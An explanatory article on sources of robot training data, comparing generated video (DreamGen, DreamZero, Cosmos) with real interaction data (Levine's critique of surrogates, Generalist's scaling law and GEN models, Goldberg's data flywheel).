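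NVIDIA, the most prominent advocate of this view, describes the goal in *DreamGen* (2025) as a move "from scaling human teleoperation data to scaling GPU compute through world models". NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so it would profit from the change, but researchers elsewhere share the basic idea. In *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), He, Guo and colleagues argue that training on large amounts of varied video teaches a model about interactions, such as the flow of liquids, that are hard to simulate with a conventional physics engine. They also warn that the amount of computation needed to generate video limits its practical use.

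### How a video model learns about motion

WAN2.1, the open video model behind most of DreamGen's experiments, learned through *flow matching*. The training program mixes a real clip with random noise, and the network predicts the change that leads from the noise to the clip:

$$z_\tau = \tau x + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert u_\theta(z_\tau, \tau, c) - (x - \varepsilon) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

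- x is the real clip in compressed form, and ε is random noise of the same size.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture z. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the clip.
- c is what the network knows about the clip, such as its first frame and a caption.
- u is the network's prediction, and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights.
- ℒ is the average squared error, which training reduces.

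Suppose one value in the clip is 0.8 and the noise in that position is −0.4. Halfway between them, the network receives 0.2 and should predict 1.2, the full distance from −0.4 to 0.8. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and follows the network's predictions in small steps until a clean clip remains.

The network learns how things move because that makes its predictions more accurate, even though nothing in the formula refers to physics. If the first frame shows a hand holding a towel by one corner and the caption describes lifting it, a network that has learned how cloth hangs will make a smaller error than one that has not. Researchers disagree about how much correct physics a network learns this way.

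### DreamGen's four steps

A generated video contains no motor commands, so a robot cannot learn from it directly. *DREAMGEN* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-step method for turning such videos into demonstrations.

The process starts with teleoperated recordings of the robot that the videos will show. For the Fourier GR1 humanoid, the team had 2,884 recordings of the robot picking up and placing objects, all from one laboratory. They fine-tuned the video model on these recordings to teach it what the robot looks like and how it moves. To preserve what the model had learned from internet video, they trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation. The language model GPT-4o judged that the original WAN2.1 video model followed none of 47 prompts for new behaviours, while a fine-tuned version followed 34.

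Next, the team gives the model a photograph of the robot and the objects in front of it, which serves as the first frame, and a written instruction, such as to water a plant from a pitcher. The model then generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. The instruction can describe something the robot has never done, and the photograph can show a room that is not in the recordings.

The third step is to work out which actions would have produced the video. One of the two methods the team tried was an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that receives two frames and infers the actions that carried the robot from one to the other. If the gripper is beside a cup in one frame and around it in the next, the network outputs the joint movements in between. Inferring actions is easier than choosing them, as a policy must, because the second frame already shows the outcome. The network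 learns from the same real recordings as the video model. Jang and colleagues gave it no instructions or joint readings, because they wanted it to learn only how the robot moves. A network trained on picking and placing can therefore also label a video of pouring, since the arm's joints work the same way in both. Its labels describe movement but not how hard the robot should press.

A *latent action model* can learn without recorded commands. Its encoder compares a frame with the frame one second later and compresses the difference into a short code. Its decoder must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code is too small to hold a whole picture, so the encoder learns to store mainly what changed. In DreamGen, each code consists of 16 symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 48 bits, but the policy learns from the finer values that the encoder computes before rounding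 them to symbols. The model trained on 5,721 hours of video, about 39% of it showing people and the rest real or simulated robots. A policy also needs real demonstrations to connect the codes with the movement of the robot's joints, because the codes are not motor commands.

The two kinds of label worked about equally well in simulation. Jang and colleagues mostly used the inverse dynamics model, because it lets a policy train on generated data alone.

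In the last step, a policy trains on the labelled videos, which the team calls *neural trajectories*, just as it would on teleoperated demonstrations. The videos contain no joint readings, so the team fills those inputs with zeros. When real demonstrations exist, the policy trains on both kinds, which roboticists call *co-training*, and each kind supplies half of the training examples. With 10 real and 300 generated demonstrations, each real one comes up 30 times as often as each generated one.

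### Adding generated data to a few real demonstrations

Jang and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks with three real robots: the GR1, a Franka arm and the SO-100, an arm that costs about 100 dollars. They collected 40 to 100 real demonstrations of each task but used only 10 to 25 in the main experiment, to imitate a data shortage. The table gives the scores of GR00T N1, NVIDIA's policy at the time, when trained on the small real set, on that set plus generated data, and on the full real set.

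| Robot and task | Small real set | Generated | Score, small real set | Score, with generated data | Score, full real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1, hammering | 10 | 300 | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| GR1, wiping | 10 | 300 | 37% | 49% | 50% |
| GR1, folding | 25 | 300 | 27% | 37% | 67% |
| GR1, stacking bowls | 10 | 300 | 25% | 35% | 85% |
| Franka, picking and placing | 10 | 100 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
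| Franka, stacking cubes | 10 | 100 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Franka, scooping sweets | 10 | 100 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| SO-100, placing a strawberry | 10 | 40 | 17% | 26% | 36% |
| SO-100, noughts and crosses | 13 | 50 | 25% | 65% | 40% |

Generated data raised the average score from 37% to 46.4% on the GR1, from 23% to 37% on the Franka and from 21% to 45.5% on the SO-100. The GR1 had only ten attempts per task, so most of the differences on individual tasks could be luck. But the score rose in all nine tasks, which would happen only about once in 500 times if the generated data made no difference.

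The full real set did better still in eight of the nine tasks, often by a wide margin, and averaged 69% on the GR1. Generated data therefore helps a developer who has only a few demonstrations, but recording more of them helps more. The exception was noughts and crosses, where 13 real recordings with 50 generated ones beat 50 real recordings by 25 percentage points. The SO-100 recording counts also understate the amount of real data, because each recording contained several attempts. After the team split them up, the small real sets contained 68 attempts at placing the strawberry and 44 at noughts and crosses.

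The paper calls these scores success rates, but they include partial credit. In the hammering task, a robot earned half a point for picking up the hammer and a full point for hitting the nail, so a robot that always picked up the hammer but never hit the nail would score 50%. Folding and wiping had three levels of credit.

The benefit also depended on the policy. On the GR1, the average score of Diffusion Policy, an older design, rose from 22% to 27%, but its hammering score fell from 35% to 15%. Jang and colleagues suspect that GR00T N1 gained more because it treats real and generated demonstrations as if they came from different robots, with separate components for each kind of action. That may limit the harm from the missing joint readings.

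When it appeared, DreamGen described tasks such as folding and wiping up liquids as infeasible for simulators. This limitation was a large part of the case for video, but the argument has weakened since. Docca reports that NVIDIA's own simulation software can now model cables, cloth and the way a strawberry deforms in a robot's grip, and Berkeley's coding agent simulated a sponge in under an hour.

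### New behaviours and unfamiliar rooms

A method that could teach a robot tasks nobody had demonstrated would save far more labour than one that only added demonstrations of a known task. To test whether generated video could do this, Jang and colleagues chose 14 behaviours missing from the GR1's 2,884 recordings, such as opening a laptop, ironing a shirt and using a vacuum cleaner. They generated 50 videos of each and trained GR00T N1 on those alone. For comparison, they trained another copy on the real pick-and-place recordings.

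The policy trained on generated videos scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for the comparison policy. Scores rose from 0% to 90% for pressing a keyboard and from 0% to 55% for vacuuming, but reached only 10% for closing a lunchbox and 15% for lighting a candle. Both averages include partial credit. Picking up the bottle earned half a point in the water-pouring task, so the comparison policy could have scored its 40% there without pouring anything. The policy trained on generated videos likely completed fewer than 43.2% of its tasks.

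The team then took photographs in ten places where it had never recorded the robot. It generated videos for 13 tasks there, six of them variations on picking and placing and seven of them new behaviours. The average score was 28.5%. The comparison policy, having seen only the laboratory, scored zero on every task. Developers have usually dealt with that problem by taking robots and operators to many rooms, but DreamGen needed only someone to photograph the new places.

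These are the most important results in the paper because the robot could not have achieved them by copying the real recordings. Those recordings contained no ironing, so the knowledge of what ironing looks like must have come from the video model's earlier training, which NVIDIA's argument depends on. A score of 28.5% is much too low for a useful robot, however, and Jang and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple. Both the video model and the inverse dynamics model also learned from the 2,884 real recordings, and the team has not shown that the method can teach a robot new behaviours without any recordings. People also had to think of the new tasks, arrange the objects and photograph the first frame of each video, though Jang and colleagues hope that image generators will eventually produce these frames.

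### More videos and better videos

For data collection to become a matter of computing power, performance has to keep rising as computers generate more videos. Jang and colleagues tested this in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, where they could run far more trials than on real robots. They trained a video model on 1,200 human demonstrations recorded in the simulator and generated up to 240,000 videos, or 10,000 per task. They then trained GR00T N1 with different amounts of RoboCasa's own demonstrations.

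| Benchmark demonstrations per task | Success without generated data | Success with 240,000 generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.6% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

The improvement was roughly *log-linear*, meaning each tenfold increase in the number of videos added about the same number of percentage points. It is encouraging that the curve had not flattened by 240,000 videos, but each further gain of the same size requires ten times as many videos. Going from 100 to 300 benchmark demonstrations per task added 17.5 points, more than twice as much as adding 10,000 generated videos per task to the original 100 demonstrations.

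The policy trained only on generated data averaged a 20.6% success rate, slightly better than with 30 demonstrations per task. But the video model had itself learned from 50 demonstrations per task. A policy trained directly on those 50 would probably have scored between 17.4% and 32.1%, so generating videos may not have improved on using the demonstrations directly. Results also varied widely by task. With generated data alone, the policy succeeded about 29% of the time at tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons, but only 4.5% of the time at the eight pick-and-place tasks. When the policy also had 300 benchmark demonstrations per task, adding the generated videos helped pick-and-place most, raising success from 23% to 40%, while the average for the other tasks rose by only three points. Perhaps the policy learned to grasp precisely from the benchmark demonstrations and could then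 learn from the videos to handle objects in more positions.

Generating the 240,000 videos took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or 81,000 GPU-hours, which is about 20 minutes for each video. Even if every video lasted ten seconds, each GPU would have produced only half a minute of robot data an hour, compared with about 53 minutes for MolmoBot's simulator. The GPUs were not necessarily comparable, but that could not explain a difference of about a hundredfold. A simulator is therefore the better choice for simple pick-and-place data. Generated video is worth the extra computation only for tasks and places that are hard to simulate.

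Supporters of generated video can reply that the models are improving quickly. When Jang and colleagues replayed some of the inferred actions on a simulated GR1, most of the problems came from the videos rather than the inverse dynamics model. Better video models should therefore lead to better robots without changing the rest of the method. The team also scored eight video models on whether their clips followed instructions and looked physically plausible, then trained policies on 7,000 videos from each. The higher-scoring models generally produced better policies. But four of the eight had no fine-tuning on robot recordings and scored very low on following instructions, so part of that relationship may only reflect the difference between fine-tuned models and the rest.

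### Generating video and actions together

DreamGen infers actions only after the video is complete. If the inverse dynamics model misreads a frame, the policy learns an action that doesn't match the picture. *VAG* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid such mismatches by generating the video and actions together. One network generates the video and another generates the actions, both starting from noise. At each step, the video network passes a summary of its current estimate of the video to the action network, which uses it to refine the actions. After 35 steps, the system has produced about nine seconds of video and a matching series of actions.

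The summary averages the compressed video over its whole length and area, which leaves only 16 numbers. That average can hardly specify where a hand is in each frame, so the action network probably relies heavily on the typical movements in its training data. Information also flows only from the video to the actions, so the actions cannot correct the video, a weakness that Lang and colleagues plan to address.

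The VAG team compared it with two systems that infer actions from VAG's finished videos. On 200 test recordings from a real AgiBot G1 robot, VAG's actions stayed within a fixed error of the real ones in 45% of cases, against 29% for the better of the other two systems. When the team replayed the actions in a simulator, the robot completed the task 62% of the time with VAG and 54% with that system. The comparison did not include DreamGen's own inverse dynamics model.

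Lang and colleagues also tested whether VAG's output helps train a policy. They fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on 20 real demonstrations of moving tableware, and it succeeded in 7 of 20 trials (35%). A copy that first trained on VAG's synthetic demonstrations succeeded in 11 (55%). A difference of four trials could easily be chance. The comparison was also uneven, because VAG had learned from 131 real recordings that the first copy of π0.5 was not trained on. The team generated its synthetic demonstrations from the opening frames and instructions of its recordings. It does not report training π0.5 directly on the 131 recordings, which would have shown whether generation added anything.

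### Video models that control robots

A system that generates matching video and actions can also control a robot directly. The robot's cameras supply the first frame, the model predicts what should happen next and which actions will bring it about, and the robot carries out those actions. Such a system, called a *world action model*, needs no generated dataset because the video model itself serves as the policy.

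Jang and colleagues had kept the two apart in 2025 partly because the best video models were too slow to run alongside a robot. Less than a year later, many of the same researchers had removed that obstacle. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, which they built from a version of WAN2.1 with 14 billion parameters. They express its task as a product of two probabilities:

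$$p(v, a \mid o, c, q) = p(v \mid o, c, q)\; p(a \mid o, v, q)$$

- v is the video of the next moments, and a is the series of actions over the same period.
- o is what the cameras have recorded so far, c is the instruction, and q is the state of the robot's joints.

The first factor on the right is video prediction, and the second is an inverse dynamics model. DreamGen uses a separate network for each. DreamZero learns both in one network, which removes the noise from video and actions together. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) explains that the compressed video and a list of up to 32 numbers for each action form a single sample, and that the network predicts the change for the whole sample, as in flow matching for video alone.

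After each 1.6 seconds of actions, the system replaces the frames it predicted with the frames the cameras recorded, then predicts again. Errors in the video therefore do not build up the way they do when a model keeps extending its own output. The original program needed 5.7 seconds to plan each 1.6 seconds of movement, which would have left the robot standing still most of the time. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, fast enough for about seven predictions a second. Part of the saving came from training the network to produce clean actions while its predicted video is still mostly noise, so at full speed the system never finishes generating the video.

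Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation with an AgiBot G1 in 22 homes, shops, offices and other places. They compared it with GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models that had already been trained on thousands of hours of robot data and were then trained on the same 500 hours. All the tests took place in new surroundings with new objects. On ten kinds of task that appeared in the training data, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the steps on average, compared with 27.4% for the better of the other two models. On ten kinds that were not in the training data, such as untying shoelaces and ironing, it completed 39.5%, compared with 16.3%.

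Ye and colleagues argue that a vision-language-action model pretrained on still pictures and text learns what a shoelace is but not how it comes undone. The results support this explanation, although the progress scores give credit for unfinished attempts. In a similar test on a Franka arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of attempts, while π0.5 made 33% progress and finished 7.5%. DreamZero's advantage shrank when there was plenty of training data for a task. After 33 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations or 40 hours of table-clearing, it did about as well as its competitors, although it remained clearly better at packing fruit.

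Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the video, which the robot then followed accurately. Ye and colleagues conclude, as DreamGen's developers did, that better video models will lead directly to better robots. They also found that DreamZero learned more from varied recordings than from the same number of hours of repeated tasks.

World action models also reduce the need for labelled data, because part of their training is predicting video, which requires no motor commands. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, gave DreamZero a relative improvement of more than 42% on unfamiliar tasks. The approach spread quickly, and by September 2026 it had its own survey, *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026).

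NVIDIA adopted the design for GR00T 2, its main robot model, in November 2026. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports that GR00T 2's pretraining used about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled comparison, more human video raised progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. The finished model succeeded 40% of the time across 50 new tasks without any demonstrations of them. It also learned to line and wet a laboratory filter from human demonstrations alone, and succeeded 65% of the time.

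This is strong evidence that video prediction helps a robot learn, but weaker evidence that computing power can replace data collection. People wearing head-mounted cameras recorded more than 90% of those hours, and the published breakdown contains no generated video. NVIDIA's most capable robot model uses a video generator mainly to learn from real footage.

### NVIDIA's tools in late 2026

NVIDIA also turned DreamGen into GR00T-Dreams, a ready-made workflow that developers can use to produce large numbers of synthetic robot demonstrations. Its Cosmos family of general video models is also the foundation for GR00T 2. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a version that handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one network, which removes the need to connect separate models for each. Its developers expect it to provide synthetic data, a starting point for robot policies and an environment for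 training them.

In November 2026, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced further open models in the family. One of them, Sim-Transfer, combines generated video with a physics simulator. According to *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026), the simulator calculates contacts and distances, and a network turns the result into realistic camera images. O'Shei considers this far more reliable than having a network predict the physics too. Another of the new models, Sim-Bimanual, attempts that prediction from a robot's joint values. Sim-Transfer loses the main attraction of generated video, because someone has to model the towel again. In return, the developer knows the robot's exact movements and does not have to infer them from pictures.

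NVIDIA also combines the two methods in the other direction. Docca describes a workflow that converts video of people into simulated robot demonstrations. Docca also describes GRAIL, a research project that uses world models to help produce objects and scenes for simulators.

NVIDIA's newest product for generating datasets, Cosmos Data Factory, is a set of workflows that a coding agent can run from two prompts (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA claims that it assembles datasets up to 60 times faster than traditional methods and generates driving scenarios at a forty-fifth of the cost. Its five example uses are producing driving scenes, changing the attributes of images for search systems, varying the weather and lighting in videos, depicting rare events such as a fall in a warehouse, and creating pictures of defective products. These uses supply training data for systems that drive or interpret images,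 but none produces demonstrations of a robot handling objects.

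## The case for real interaction data

People wearing cameras supplied most of the recordings behind NVIDIA's GR00T 2, rather than a simulator or a video generator. Another group of researchers expects robots to keep learning mostly from recordings of real hands and grippers touching real objects, with synthetic data as a supplement, but they disagree about where the recordings should come from. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, wants them from robots. Generalist gets nearly all of its data from people wearing pincers. Goldberg wants robots to collect data while they do paid work.

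### Levine's argument against surrogates

Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* criticizes *surrogate data*, which stands in for a robot's own experience and includes simulation, videos of people and recordings made with handheld grippers. The title compares such data to a spork, a poor substitute for both a spoon and a fork. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, from the venture capital firm Wing, sums up his objection as a translation problem, because someone has to work out how the surrogate corresponds to the robot, a step that teleoperation makes unnecessary.

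The argument starts from the claim that surrogate data helps only where it overlaps with reality. For example, a recording of a person opening a jar with a handheld gripper is useful only if the robot's arm can make the same movement and the policy treats the two situations as alike. The robot's wrist may not turn as far as the person's did, or the policy may learn to make the movement only when a human arm is in the picture.

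Next, Levine argues that the overlap shrinks as models improve. A small network may not distinguish a simulated mug from a real one. A larger network can detect the difference from the shadows, or from the unnaturally even way the simulated mug slides, and learn one behaviour for the simulator and another for reality. Developers can try to hide such differences, for example by masking the person's arm or removing detail from the images, but Levine likens this to lobotomizing the model. Large models are valuable because they detect subtle patterns, and a model that cannot detect the simulator's flaws may also miss details that matter in a real kitchen.

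One reader replied that the essay was close to a tautology, since real data is obviously the best thing to train on. The reader thought it more useful to ask how much real data a robot needs, and gave the example of tennis players, who can develop most of their skill in drills before moving on to strong opponents. Levine answered that quite a few people had called the essay obvious, but half of them meant obviously right and half meant obviously wrong.

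Abhinav Gupta of Skild also uses a tennis analogy, but to defend simulation. The Next Web (2026) quotes him saying that nobody becomes Roger Federer by watching videos of him, because a player has to practise. Skild has its robots practise in simulation, then uses a small amount of real data to prepare them for specific jobs. Neither tennis analogy shows how closely a robot's training has to resemble its real work.

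Some evidence already counts against the claim about larger models. GR00T N1 gained more from generated videos than an older policy did, and DreamGen suggests this may be because GR00T N1 treated real and generated demonstrations as coming from different robots. If so, telling the two apart helped, because the policy could learn from the videos without copying their defects. MolmoBot is a less direct counterexample. It learned to handle objects from simulated demonstrations alone, so it had no real robot recordings from which to learn the difference. Levine's argument applies most clearly to policies trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. A direct test would train small and large models on the same mixtures and check whether the large ones gained less from the synthetic part.

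Levine took a more moderate position in conversation. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), asked him why robots can't learn in simulators as pilots do. Levine replied that pilots know they will be responsible for a few hundred passengers, so they use the simulator to learn about the aircraft. A model trained on several kinds of data has no such purpose, he said, and learns each kind separately, like someone who plays a flight video game to win and later has to fly a real plane.

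Patel suggested scoring a model on how much its practice in simulation improves its performance in reality. Levine answered that any such scheme requires the ability to train the model on the real task. He also suspected that the scheme might be unnecessary, because powerful models trained on real data become much better at using other data. Language models can learn from synthetic text, he said, because they first learned from a great deal of real text. This suggests training on real data first and surrogates afterwards. It also softens the essay's argument, because a model with enough real experience could detect that a simulator is wrong about friction and still learn from it where to place the cups.

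Finally, Levine told Patel that experience a system invents for itself lets it rehearse and compare options, but cannot teach it anything more about the world. By this argument, a robot cannot improve indefinitely by imagining more of what it has already seen. A physics simulator could still teach it something new, because the programmer's equations can contain knowledge that the robot lacks. A video model could too, if it learned something from internet footage that the robot's own recordings leave out.

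### A scaling law for physical data

Levine's argument would matter little if real data were too expensive to collect in large amounts. Generalist claims to have solved that problem, and to have found a rule for how much each addition to its data improves a model. The rule resembles the *scaling laws* that language model developers use to predict the benefit of more data and computing power. For a given task, Generalist writes it as:

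$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

- D is the size of the pretraining dataset, counted in action trajectories.
- L(D) is the model's error when it predicts the next action in the task, after further training on a fixed amount of data for that task.
- D_c and α_D are constants that the company fits to its experiments. The error is 1 when D equals D_c, and a larger α_D means that the error falls faster.

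With illustrative values of 1,000 trajectories for D_c and 0.2 for α_D, the error with a million trajectories is (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000)^0.2, or about 0.25. It falls to 0.16 with ten million, 0.10 with a hundred million and 0.06 with a billion. Every tenfold increase in data removes 37% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data. If α_D were 0.1, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much. A company that knows the exponent can therefore estimate the cost of an improvement before paying for it. Generalist used its fitted curve to predict how well a model would handle clothes in a real workplace after pretraining on a billion trajectories.

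The formula can hold only over a limited range, because it implies that enough data would reduce the error almost to zero. Two people sorting the same pile of clothes will pick up different garments first, and no model can predict their choices perfectly. Scaling laws for language models often include a constant for this kind of unpredictability, which this formula lacks.

Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different-sized portions of its dataset, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Versions pretrained on more data predicted the next action better in all 16. This is useful evidence because the company varied the amount of pretraining data while keeping the later training the same.

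A low prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will finish the job, because a policy can match a recording closely for a minute and still lose its grip at a critical moment. Generalist therefore also compared the models on real robots in blind trials. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often, even with only 5.6 hours of task data. Different people had collected the pretraining and task data in different places, so the models could not simply have memorised the test settings. The highest success rates, up to 99%, required all of the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data.

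More data helped only if the model was big enough. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) soon stopped improving as pretraining continued, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. Generalist calls the stalling "ossification" and describes the change in behavior between model sizes as a phase transition. Three sizes are too few to establish a sharp threshold, but the result suggests that earlier researchers could have underestimated the value of robot data because their models were too small to benefit from it.

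The company has published less evidence for its view that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets collected by its partners, some by recording specific tasks and others by letting people do anything they liked. In each of three groups of tasks, the best and worst datasets differed by less than 5% in prediction error. The published results don't include the size of each dataset, so readers cannot compare the effect of quality with that of volume.

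### From GEN-0 to GEN-1.5

GEN-1, announced in April 2026, is Generalist's best evidence that this approach can produce useful robots. The company reported success rates on three tasks for GEN-1, GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 with no pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
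| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearest measure of what pretraining contributed, because both versions used the GEN-0 design. The rise from 64% to 99% had several causes: Generalist nearly doubled the data, used more computing power, changed its training methods and let the robots learn from their own attempts. It also credits software that runs alongside the trained network, which is why it considers GEN-1 a system rather than just a model.

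Generalist also showed GEN-1 servicing vacuums more than 200 times in a row, folding 200 boxes and packing 1,800 blocks without human help. A robot with a 99% success rate would complete 200 attempts without a failure only about 13% of the time, so either GEN-1 was more reliable than that or the company selected good runs. GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it tried, and the company says some jobs need greater reliability or speed than it offers.

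Each result took about an hour of robot data, but other Generalist projects have needed more. The company collected data in its own offices for a demonstration called "a thousand hands", according to a team member quoted by The Robot Report. The amounts ranged from two hours, for a peeler, to about 80 hours.

By August 2026, pretraining had reduced the data needed for new tasks even further. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a task after receiving one 3- to 12-second recording of it, with no further training. A person makes the recording with a pair of handheld grippers, and the recording stays in the model's 30-second memory while the model controls the robot. The model succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small rounds of training on five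 minutes of data for each task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

A few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot how to grip and twist. Such a recording can only indicate which of the model's existing skills to use, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. The ten rounds of training changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. The outlet reports that Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, regards learning from one demonstration as a holy grail of robotics and GEN-1.5 as the best result so far.

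One experiment with GEN-1.5 supports what Levine told Patel. Generalist recorded demonstrations of some tasks in a simulator and gave them to the model as examples. The model, which had never trained on simulated data, then performed the tasks on a real robot. Its training with real objects was apparently enough for it to interpret the simulated robot's actions and adapt them to a real scene. If this works for more complicated tasks, simulators could become a convenient way to show robots which task to do, even if the robots learn the necessary skills elsewhere.

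### Is data still the limit?

In November 2025, Generalist declared that robotics was no longer limited by data. The claim is more plausible if it means that robot developers can now buy more data when they need it, as they buy computing power, than if it is taken literally. GEN-1 supports this reading for simple, repetitive tasks, for which half a million hours of pretraining and a short period of extra training were enough. But Generalist's own scaling law predicts that models will keep improving as the dataset grows, and the company was still adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week.

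Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, thinks the industry may need about 100 million hours of data before robots can follow open-ended instructions and complete common household and workplace tasks 70–80% of the time (董, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, 2026). That is about 200 times what Generalist had for GEN-1. Collecting it would take around 190 years at 10,000 hours a week. At the rate Figure receives video from the public, it would take a little over six years, if every upload were usable.

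Yao's figure is a guess about a scale nobody has tried, but it shows that the amount of data needed depends heavily on the goal. A company may already have enough to train a robot to fold boxes, but may not have enough to train one to handle whatever it finds in a stranger's kitchen.

### Recordings of people are surrogates too

Levine counts handheld grippers among his surrogates, and Generalist's pincers are similar. GEN-1's pretraining included no data from a robot's body, so the model had to learn both how the robot moves and how to do the task from the same hour or so of robot data. Generalist's results are therefore strong evidence for recordings of real contact, but they also show that a good surrogate can replace most robot data. The larger GEN-0 models benefited more from these recordings than the smaller ones, although Levine's argument might suggest the opposite. Pincers may be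 an unusually favourable case, though, because they resemble a robot's gripper.

In some ways, such devices produce better data than teleoperation. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, explains that remote operators slow down when they cannot feel what the robot touches, and that a policy trained on their demonstrations is slow too. Someone using a handheld gripper does the task directly and can feel the object resist. Generalist credits its devices with part of GEN-1's speed. With GEN-1, a robot folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0 on identical boxes.

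The devices leave out the rest of the robot. A pair of pincers can record where its tips went and how far they opened, but the person's shoulder and elbow made the movement. A robot arm may be unable to reach the same place from the same angle, and its motors respond with different delays. Head-mounted cameras leave out more. The wearer can make movements that a gripper can't, so a developer also has to decide how five fingers correspond to two.

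That disadvantage depends on the robot. One of Levine's readers argued that a humanoid with dexterous hands has more in common with a person than with an arm with a two-fingered gripper. For such a humanoid, recordings of people using their bare hands might be a better source of training data than teleoperated recordings from another kind of robot. Data from a real robot can also be a surrogate if that robot differs enough from the one being trained.

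Recordings of people also come from a wider range of places. Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) objects that most teleoperated data comes from laboratories or from sites where robots already work. A person with a camera can record in any workshop or kitchen. Goldberg is sceptical of ordinary video. He considers it extremely difficult to recover the exact three-dimensional movement of fingers from a flat picture, and he does not expect researchers to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. The newer collections reduce this difficulty by tracking the hands with sensors as well as filming them.

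### Generalist's case against borrowed pretraining

Most robot policies start from a model already trained on text and images or on video. In an essay published after GEN-1, Generalist describes such pretraining as a crutch for developers who don't have enough data on physical interaction. About 99% of GEN-1's parameters were trained from scratch. The company predicts that other developers will also give up this pretraining as physical data becomes more plentiful. It regards the enthusiasm for world models in early 2026 as a fashion, like the earlier one for vision-language-action models.

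Generalist objects to researchers choosing a method before a goal, not to the techniques themselves. Its founders helped invent vision-language-action models, and the company has experimented with ideas from world models. It prefers to measure progress by how little robot data a new task requires to reach a given success rate, whatever kind of model is used.

Andrew Barry, a co-founder of Generalist, told the podcast Automated (2026) that Wikipedia was not very helpful for dexterous robots, which need to know about things like friction. A model's capacity is limited, he said, so any part a developer fills with Wikipedia can't be used for more examples of skilled handling.

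The essay doesn't compare two models trained on the same physical data, one with borrowed pretraining and one without. GEN-1 therefore shows that borrowed pretraining is unnecessary for some tasks, but not that it wouldn't have helped. DreamZero's results suggest that it does help, since the model started with internet video and did better on unfamiliar tasks than competitors with more robot data. Generalist could reply that DreamZero learned from only 500 hours of robot recordings, and that borrowed pretraining should help most when robot data is scarce.

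General-purpose language models pose another problem for Barry's view. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was remarkably good. The roboticist Eric Jang also finds that models such as Astra are starting to do robotic tasks quite competently, although millions of people use the same models for other work. Knowledge from text and images evidently helps robots more than Barry's remark suggests. But a robot that is painting can stop to look at the canvas and correct its next stroke, which it has no time to do when catching a slipping glass. Tasks that depend on quick reactions to contact are therefore a better test of whether physical data is irreplaceable.

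### Putting engineered robots to work

Collecting data from people is expensive, and the money has to be spent before the robots earn anything. Goldberg wants companies to put robots to useful work for paying customers and keep the recordings as training data. He accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually outperform hand-designed methods, but he doubts that investors will wait that long. In the meantime, he recommends what he calls good old-fashioned engineering.

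Engineers using this approach divide a job into modules. In a parcel-sorting robot, one program might locate the parcel in the camera image, another calculate the joint angles needed for the gripper to reach it, and a third plan a path that avoids collisions. Engineers can test each module and replace it when a better one appears. Some modules can be neural networks, so the approach can include learning. A single network trained to go directly from camera images to motor commands is harder to repair because its faults are not confined to one part.

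Goldberg recommends starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay nearly the same. Engineering makes the robot reliable enough for a customer, and people step in when it gets stuck. Recordings of the robot's work then improve it and help it learn a related job, which produces new kinds of recordings. Roboticists call this cycle a *data flywheel*. Ambi's robots progressed from sorting parcels to stacking them, and Waymo's driverless taxis progressed from driving on city streets to merging on highways.

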